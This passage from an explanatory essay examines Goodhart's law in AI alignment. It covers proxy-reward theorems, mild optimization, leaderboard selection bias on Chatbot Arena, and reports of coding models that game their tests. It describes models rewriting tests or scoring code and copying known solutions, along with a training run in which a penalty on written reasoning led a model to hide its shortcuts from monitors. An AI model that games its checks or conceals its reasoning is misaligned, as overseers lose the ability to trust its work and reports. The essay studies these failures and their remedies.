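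The theorem is about what could go wrong, and a drop in true reward from 0.6 to 0.5 makes a proxy hackable just as a disaster would. In this example, an AI that fully optimized the proxy would follow the best policy anyway. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to the strong version. Under that test, hacking occurs only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving.

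Under some conditions, a small error in a proxy causes a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a little reward for something useful only as a means to the real goal. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the AI then has to spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it averages about 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 50 for each step spent holding the means, the AI maximizes its proxy reward by holding them forever and never reaching the goal.

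Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how small a proxy's error can be and still allow a catastrophe. In one of their examples, an AI sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy could match people's values on the first three and give the crash a 1. A proxy like this, wrong about only one state, exists in any finite world where people consider no state perfect. In the paper's continuous version, catastrophic proxies exist no matter how strict a test proxies must pass.

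That such proxies exist doesn't make them likely. If the proxy gave one of the four settings, picked at random, a random score between 0 and 1, the crash would score highest one time in 40. The risk is greater in larger worlds. Suppose there are a million possible states, people value none of them above 0.9, and the proxy gives random scores to 1% of them. About 1,000 of these will score above 0.9, so the AI will choose a wrongly scored state, which on average will be as good as a state drawn at random.

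By the standard of the previous section, this is not harm, because the goal has only returned to its average. But the average of all possible states of the world may be far worse than the present state, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* bases its definition of catastrophe on this difference. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function would do everything in its power to reach the highest-scoring outcomes, which may look nothing like the world people know. The paper assumes that the second case is much worse than the first, and counts as catastrophic any result below a threshold set between their values.

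The conclusion therefore doesn't require the strong version if most of the outcomes a very capable AI could bring about are far worse than the present. In that case, losing the link between proxy and goal is already a disaster. This premise is plausible, since people can live only in a narrow range of conditions, but it is a claim about the world and not part of Goodhart's law.

### Limiting optimization and stopping early

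Several replies accept that proxies are imperfect but reject the third premise, that the pressure has to be extreme. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit the pressure, such as quantilization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an AI leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that it is hard to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

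Yudkowsky answers that a definition of mild optimization may have a loophole, which a capable AI would find. A comment on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes a related objection, that mild optimization "doesn't eliminate the bias that causes the optimizer's curse, only attenuates it". But attenuating the bias may be enough, since quantilization limits the average overestimate to a known multiple of the average overestimate for ordinary options. The objection is stronger if the ordinary options are dangerous too, or if someone keeps narrowing the selection to get a more useful AI.

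Another way to limit pressure is to stop optimizing in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often stopping early would matter. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square, and built each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one. As optimization pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and did not fall in the rest. According to the paper, Goodhart's law predicts such a fall beyond some critical point, though neither wording it quotes, the 1975 remark or the slogan, mentions one.

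Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. A walker wants to get as far north as possible but has a compass that points north-east. Following the compass works well until they reach a fence that runs east and slightly south. If they keep trying to get further north-east, they will follow the fence and move south. The fence stands for the limit on what any policy can achieve, and the angle between north and north-east stands for the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

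If the designers know the largest angle the error could have, the paper gives them a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it also misses many real gains, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the designers thought, the rule may be no better than unlimited optimization in the worst case.

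Neth considers a looser rule of stopping when things start to get worse and then building a better proxy. This is sensible for public policy, but people have to notice the decline, which may be delayed or have some other cause. With an AI, they also need the AI to let them switch it off.

### Uncertainty and better proxies

An AI could also treat its proxy as an uncertain estimate of what people want. *All I know is Goodhart*, another alignment post, refers to its author's earlier arguments that using all the known uncertainties can reduce or remove the Goodhart effect. The result by Aouad and colleagues supports this in one setting. If the proxy is a correct Bayes estimate of the goal, more optimization cannot lower the goal's expected value.

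Yudkowsky objects that the AI would be uncertain about the wrong thing. Its designers have to define a target T for it to learn, and T may differ from what they truly value. In the Arbital article's example, they define human values in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it listens when people object to its plans. Later it scans a brain, works out that T is highest when everyone is on heroin, and has no further reason to listen when people shout "stop". If the designers made the AI permanently uncertain, it might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to turn the caution off.

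The Aouad result and the heroin story are consistent, because the estimate in the story was correct for T but wrong for the true goal. The dispute is therefore whether designers can define a target that stays close enough to what people value when an AI knows far more than they do.

Proxies may also improve as AI does. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models tolerated more optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that fully optimizes a proxy repaired with feedback does no worse than a reference policy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world converges to the best possible state if people replace the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the AI leaves the other attributes unchanged.

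Neth points out that this method requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. It also works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Still, the method falls outside the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which assumes a fixed proxy that contains no information about the AI's environment beyond what the true reward reveals. People who correct a proxy after watching what an AI does add such information.

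### Two recent appeals to the law

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a cautious "Scientist AI" that stays uncertain about human intentions, argues that "increased capabilities amplify misalignment risks". It calls this growth in risk "largely a result of Goodhart's law" and states the law as a version of the slogan. Its example is a nail factory whose quota changed from the number of nails to their weight. The factory switched to huge, heavy nails that were as useless as the earlier ones.

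The slogan supports part of this, since nail counts and total weight both became bad measures of useful output. But the paper concludes that misalignment becomes more likely and more severe as capability grows. That requires the strong version of the law, in which more optimization makes results on the true goal worse. The paper's comparison with overfitting comes closer to supporting the strong version, although overfitting doesn't always get worse with more optimization either.

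The podcast host Tom Reed uses the law to reach a more reassuring conclusion, that automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in every domain. He argues that progress would have too little signal to go on, and that an isolated data centre of AI researchers would produce only a "Goodhart Singularity". His conclusion follows only if the law means that general ability stalls while the measured scores keep rising. But the law implies only that the scores would become poor evidence of general ability, which might be rising quickly or not at all. Testing Reed's claim requires evidence about how far gains on the measured tasks carry over to others.

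One side uses the slogan to predict that the goal will be ruined, and the other uses it to predict that progress toward it will stall, but the slogan implies neither outcome.

### Giving up on metrics

The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody should use metrics because they all fail. Neth comes close to this when arguing that decision procedures that maximize some function, such as cost-benefit analysis, are "often self-defeating in the long run". But Neth concludes more mildly that "Using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard."

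Neth also gives a way to decide whether to use a proxy. The loss from a proxy is the best achievable value minus the value reached by maximizing the proxy. In the example of happiness and beauty, with a minimum of 0, the loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If finding out what people truly value and maximizing it would use up more than 2.4 in value, maximizing the proxy is the better of the two options. A third option, doing nothing, is better than maximizing the proxy if the world starts at (3, 3) but not if it starts at (2, 2).

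A transport ministry that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose among three road schemes is also far from the long run that Neth's theorems describe. Because of the optimizer's curse, it should expect the winning scheme to fall somewhat short of its estimate, and lower the estimate to allow for this. Dropping the analysis would not prevent the shortfall, because officials who choose the scheme that impresses them most are also picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

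## Leaderboards, test-passing code and written reasoning as examples of the law

An AI company that releases whichever of its models scores best is picking the highest of several noisy estimates, much as the transport ministry does with its road schemes. Researchers call this Goodhart's law. They also use the name when a coding model passes its tests without writing working code, and when a model takes shortcuts but stops mentioning them in its reasoning. These three problems have different mechanisms and different remedies.

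### Picking the best of 27 entries

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI chatbots by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In this model, chatbot i beats chatbot j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is a chatbot's strength. The site reports strength on a logarithmic scale like the one used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

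In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million votes and 243 models on Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could publish the best version's score and withhold the rest. Meta had 27 private entries in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models.

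The paper opens with Goodhart's 1975 sentence and later gives the slogan as what "Goodhart's Law states". The regressional variant fits the private entries better than either wording. If all 27 entries were the same model and each score had a typical error of 10 points, which roughly matches the margins of ±20 in Singh and colleagues' own tests, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. If the entries really differed, with true strengths also spread by 10 points, the highest score would be about 28 points above the average entry, and half of that lead would be due to luck.

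Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the live site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error. It is, but a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that random variation.

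The operators have a stronger point about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 private versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says these figures depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead beats the lower-rated model about 51.6% of the time. That advantage is small, but it can still change a model's rank when four competitors are within 17 points of each other.

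LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in, and that helping companies find their best model is good. The example with 27 differing entries supports both claims, since fresh votes would remove the luck and keep the real advantage. But the bias only halves if a score pools 2,000 votes from testing with 2,000 from after the release, so the fresh votes have to replace the old ones. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label its score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

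Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and to cap private testing, for example at three versions at a time. With three identical entries, the best score would still be 8.5 points too high on average, and a cap also makes it harder for a company to find a better version. Scoring the winner only on fresh votes addresses the regressional effect more directly. The slogan would not lead anyone to that remedy, because it implies that an Arena score is unreliable for as long as companies compete for it. A score from fresh votes again accurately reflects what Arena's voters prefer, even if companies are still competing.

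### Training on the Arena's questions

Private testing also lets companies see what users ask. When Singh and colleagues went from one private entry to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

To find out how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena. They measured how often each copy beat a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge. They also tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

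| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, is not the same as the Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. But that correlation is another observed regularity, and it may not hold for models trained on Arena questions.

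Singh and colleagues call the result a risk of overfitting, but the models did far better on ArenaHard, which was not in their training data, and about as well as before on MMLU. For people whose questions resemble those of Arena users, the improvement may be real. Some of the improvement could also come from repetition, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

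Goodhart's 1975 remark fits this case well. Someone who had noticed that models with high Arena scores tend to know more would have misjudged the model in the last row, which won twice as often as the first without knowing more. The experiment does not support the strong version of the law, since MMLU scores barely changed, and with only one model per mixture, the small dip in the middle row could be chance. The experiment also shows only what companies could gain by training this way. Singh and colleagues infer that companies do so from how much is at stake.

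The variant of Goodhart's law depends on who counts as the regulator. When a company uses its Arena score to judge its own progress, the effect is causal in Garrabrant's 2017 sense, because the company raises the proxy without improving general ability. When the regulator is the Arena's operators or the public, the effect is adversarial, because the companies are responding to an incentive.

New votes would not help here, since a model trained on Arena questions will keep winning on them. Sharing the data equally would make the contest fairer, but it would not make the score a better guide to anything else. The remedy is a second test with different questions, ideally ones close to the work the reader of the ranking has in mind. The slogan does suggest looking for another measure, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard has two faults, only one of which more votes would fix.

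Singh and colleagues also describe a fault unrelated to Goodhart's law, since it can occur even when nobody aims at the score. Without announcing it, the site had almost stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models. Users' questions change over time; the share in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model therefore keeps a score based on an older mix of questions. In a simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

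### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code with automated tests, and developers of AI coding agents reward the agents for passing them. The tests are a proxy for working software.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tried its programming tasks on people and AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was hard. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that models still cheated by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing solution. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, reproduces METR's figures for what happened when the instructions changed.

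| What METR added to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Newer models do this too. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of METR's MirrorCode tasks in 2026. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard set of programming problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts.

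A model that rewrites the scoring code is manipulating the metric. The developer is the regulator and the model is the agent, so the case is adversarial, as when a teacher changes grades that a school board relies on. It is close to a cobra effect, because training has rewarded the model for raising the proxy.

Unclear instructions probably don't explain the cheating in METR's table, because asking the model not to cheat made no difference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a cleaner way to rule out misunderstanding. The researchers gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, a rule against bypassing tests, and the option to write ABORT and explain why. An honest solution fails the faulty test, so an agent that passes it has broken the rule.

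NIST, the US standards agency, treats reward hacking as something developers have to prevent by designing training tasks carefully, so that unintended solutions do not earn a high reward. On that view, the specification is at fault even when the instructions are clear, because the tests reward any code that passes. This diagnosis concerns how the model came to cheat, so it is compatible with the other, which concerns what the model does now.

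If tests cover too little, wrong code can pass without any cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, distinguishes this failure from agents actively exploiting a leak, for example by fetching the correct solution from the internet. It can be hard to tell from scores which has happened.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a common file format to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, and measured reward hacking as the drop in pass rate from the visible tests to the hidden ones. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but one of them, Claude Code, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. In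 the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One agent in the study wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs, which is plainly gaming. But Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as gaming, and a programmer whose parts work alone but fail together would produce the same gap without gaming the tests. They also found larger gaps for weaker models, as one would expect if incompetence caused much of the gap.

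The slogan is a fair description of the visible tests. When every model passes, the pass rate does not distinguish good models from poor ones, just as a 2.1 does not distinguish between graduates once they all have one. The slogan also describes METR's position. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's suite of software tasks, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

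Citing Goodhart's law doesn't explain why one model cheats and another doesn't, or whether better models should cheat more. The evidence on whether better models cheat more is mixed. In Rogero's summary, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for the GPT models. A study using a benchmark with impossible tasks found the same, except for the Claude models, while Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. A more useful explanation is that when a model cheats successfully during training, the training reinforces the cheating, which Rogero calls "almost tautologically true".

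The remedy depends on the cause. If agents rewrite the tests, developers can put the tests out of their reach and check the files for edits. If agents look up solutions, developers can restrict their access, though when the Qwen team blocked some actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. If the parts of a program do not work together, hidden tests that combine features will reveal it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was very good at catching cheating in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. Its problems were short programming puzzles, where a judge can probably spot a list of copied answers at once. That would be harder in a program of 50,000 lines.

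The slogan might have led someone to use hidden tests, because it implies that the visible ones are no longer enough. It would not have suggested locking the test files, reading the code or using "inoculation prompting". In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that a model that does it is following instructions rather than learning to defy them. According to Rogero, researchers don't understand well why this works, and it has known gaps.

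### Written reasoning as a training signal

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another AI, to find out whether a model has taken a shortcut. They are using what the model writes about its shortcuts as a proxy for the shortcuts it takes.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, while talk of shortcuts stayed roughly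 constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning.

The slogan fits this case in Strathern's sense, since she was writing about a measure that no longer tells cases apart. Suppose that 20 in every 100 solutions took a shortcut at the start, that this number then rose by 26% to about 25, and that honest solutions never mention shortcuts. At the start, about 2 of the 82 solutions with clean-looking reasoning would hide a shortcut, or 3%. By the end, about 9 of 84 would, or 11%. Someone who relied on the reasoning would be wrong about a clean-looking solution four times as often. Counting mentions would also mislead, because the number of solutions that openly took a shortcut would fall from 18 to 16 while the total number that took one rose.

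This is the causal effect under both definitions, which do not always agree. Google's training broke the link between shortcuts and talk of shortcuts, as the 2018 definition requires. It also acted on the proxy without reducing the shortcuts, as in the 2017 definition. The closest comparison is the patient whose fever comes down with paracetamol while the flu continues. Calling the case adversarial would require evidence that the model was trying to hide something. A drop in certain words is not enough, since a penalty on those words can make them rarer without any plan on the model's part.

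The figures are good evidence that the penalty made the reasoning less informative, but much weaker evidence that it made the model cheat more. The comparison Google reports is about what the model wrote, and models can learn to take more shortcuts during training for other reasons, as the coding cases show. The 26% rise therefore doesn't establish the strong version.

The remedy is to leave the written reasoning out of training and use it only for observation. Google cites the finding as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. The slogan alone would have been enough here, since anyone who took it seriously would have kept this measure from becoming a target, much as England keeps its reference test free of consequences for pupils and schools. Developers still have to discourage the shortcuts themselves, which requires checking the solutions.

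Keeping the reasoning out of training may not protect it completely. If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning mentions the fewest shortcuts, it is selecting on the same proxy. Some of the versions that look best will take few shortcuts, but others will take them and seldom mention them.
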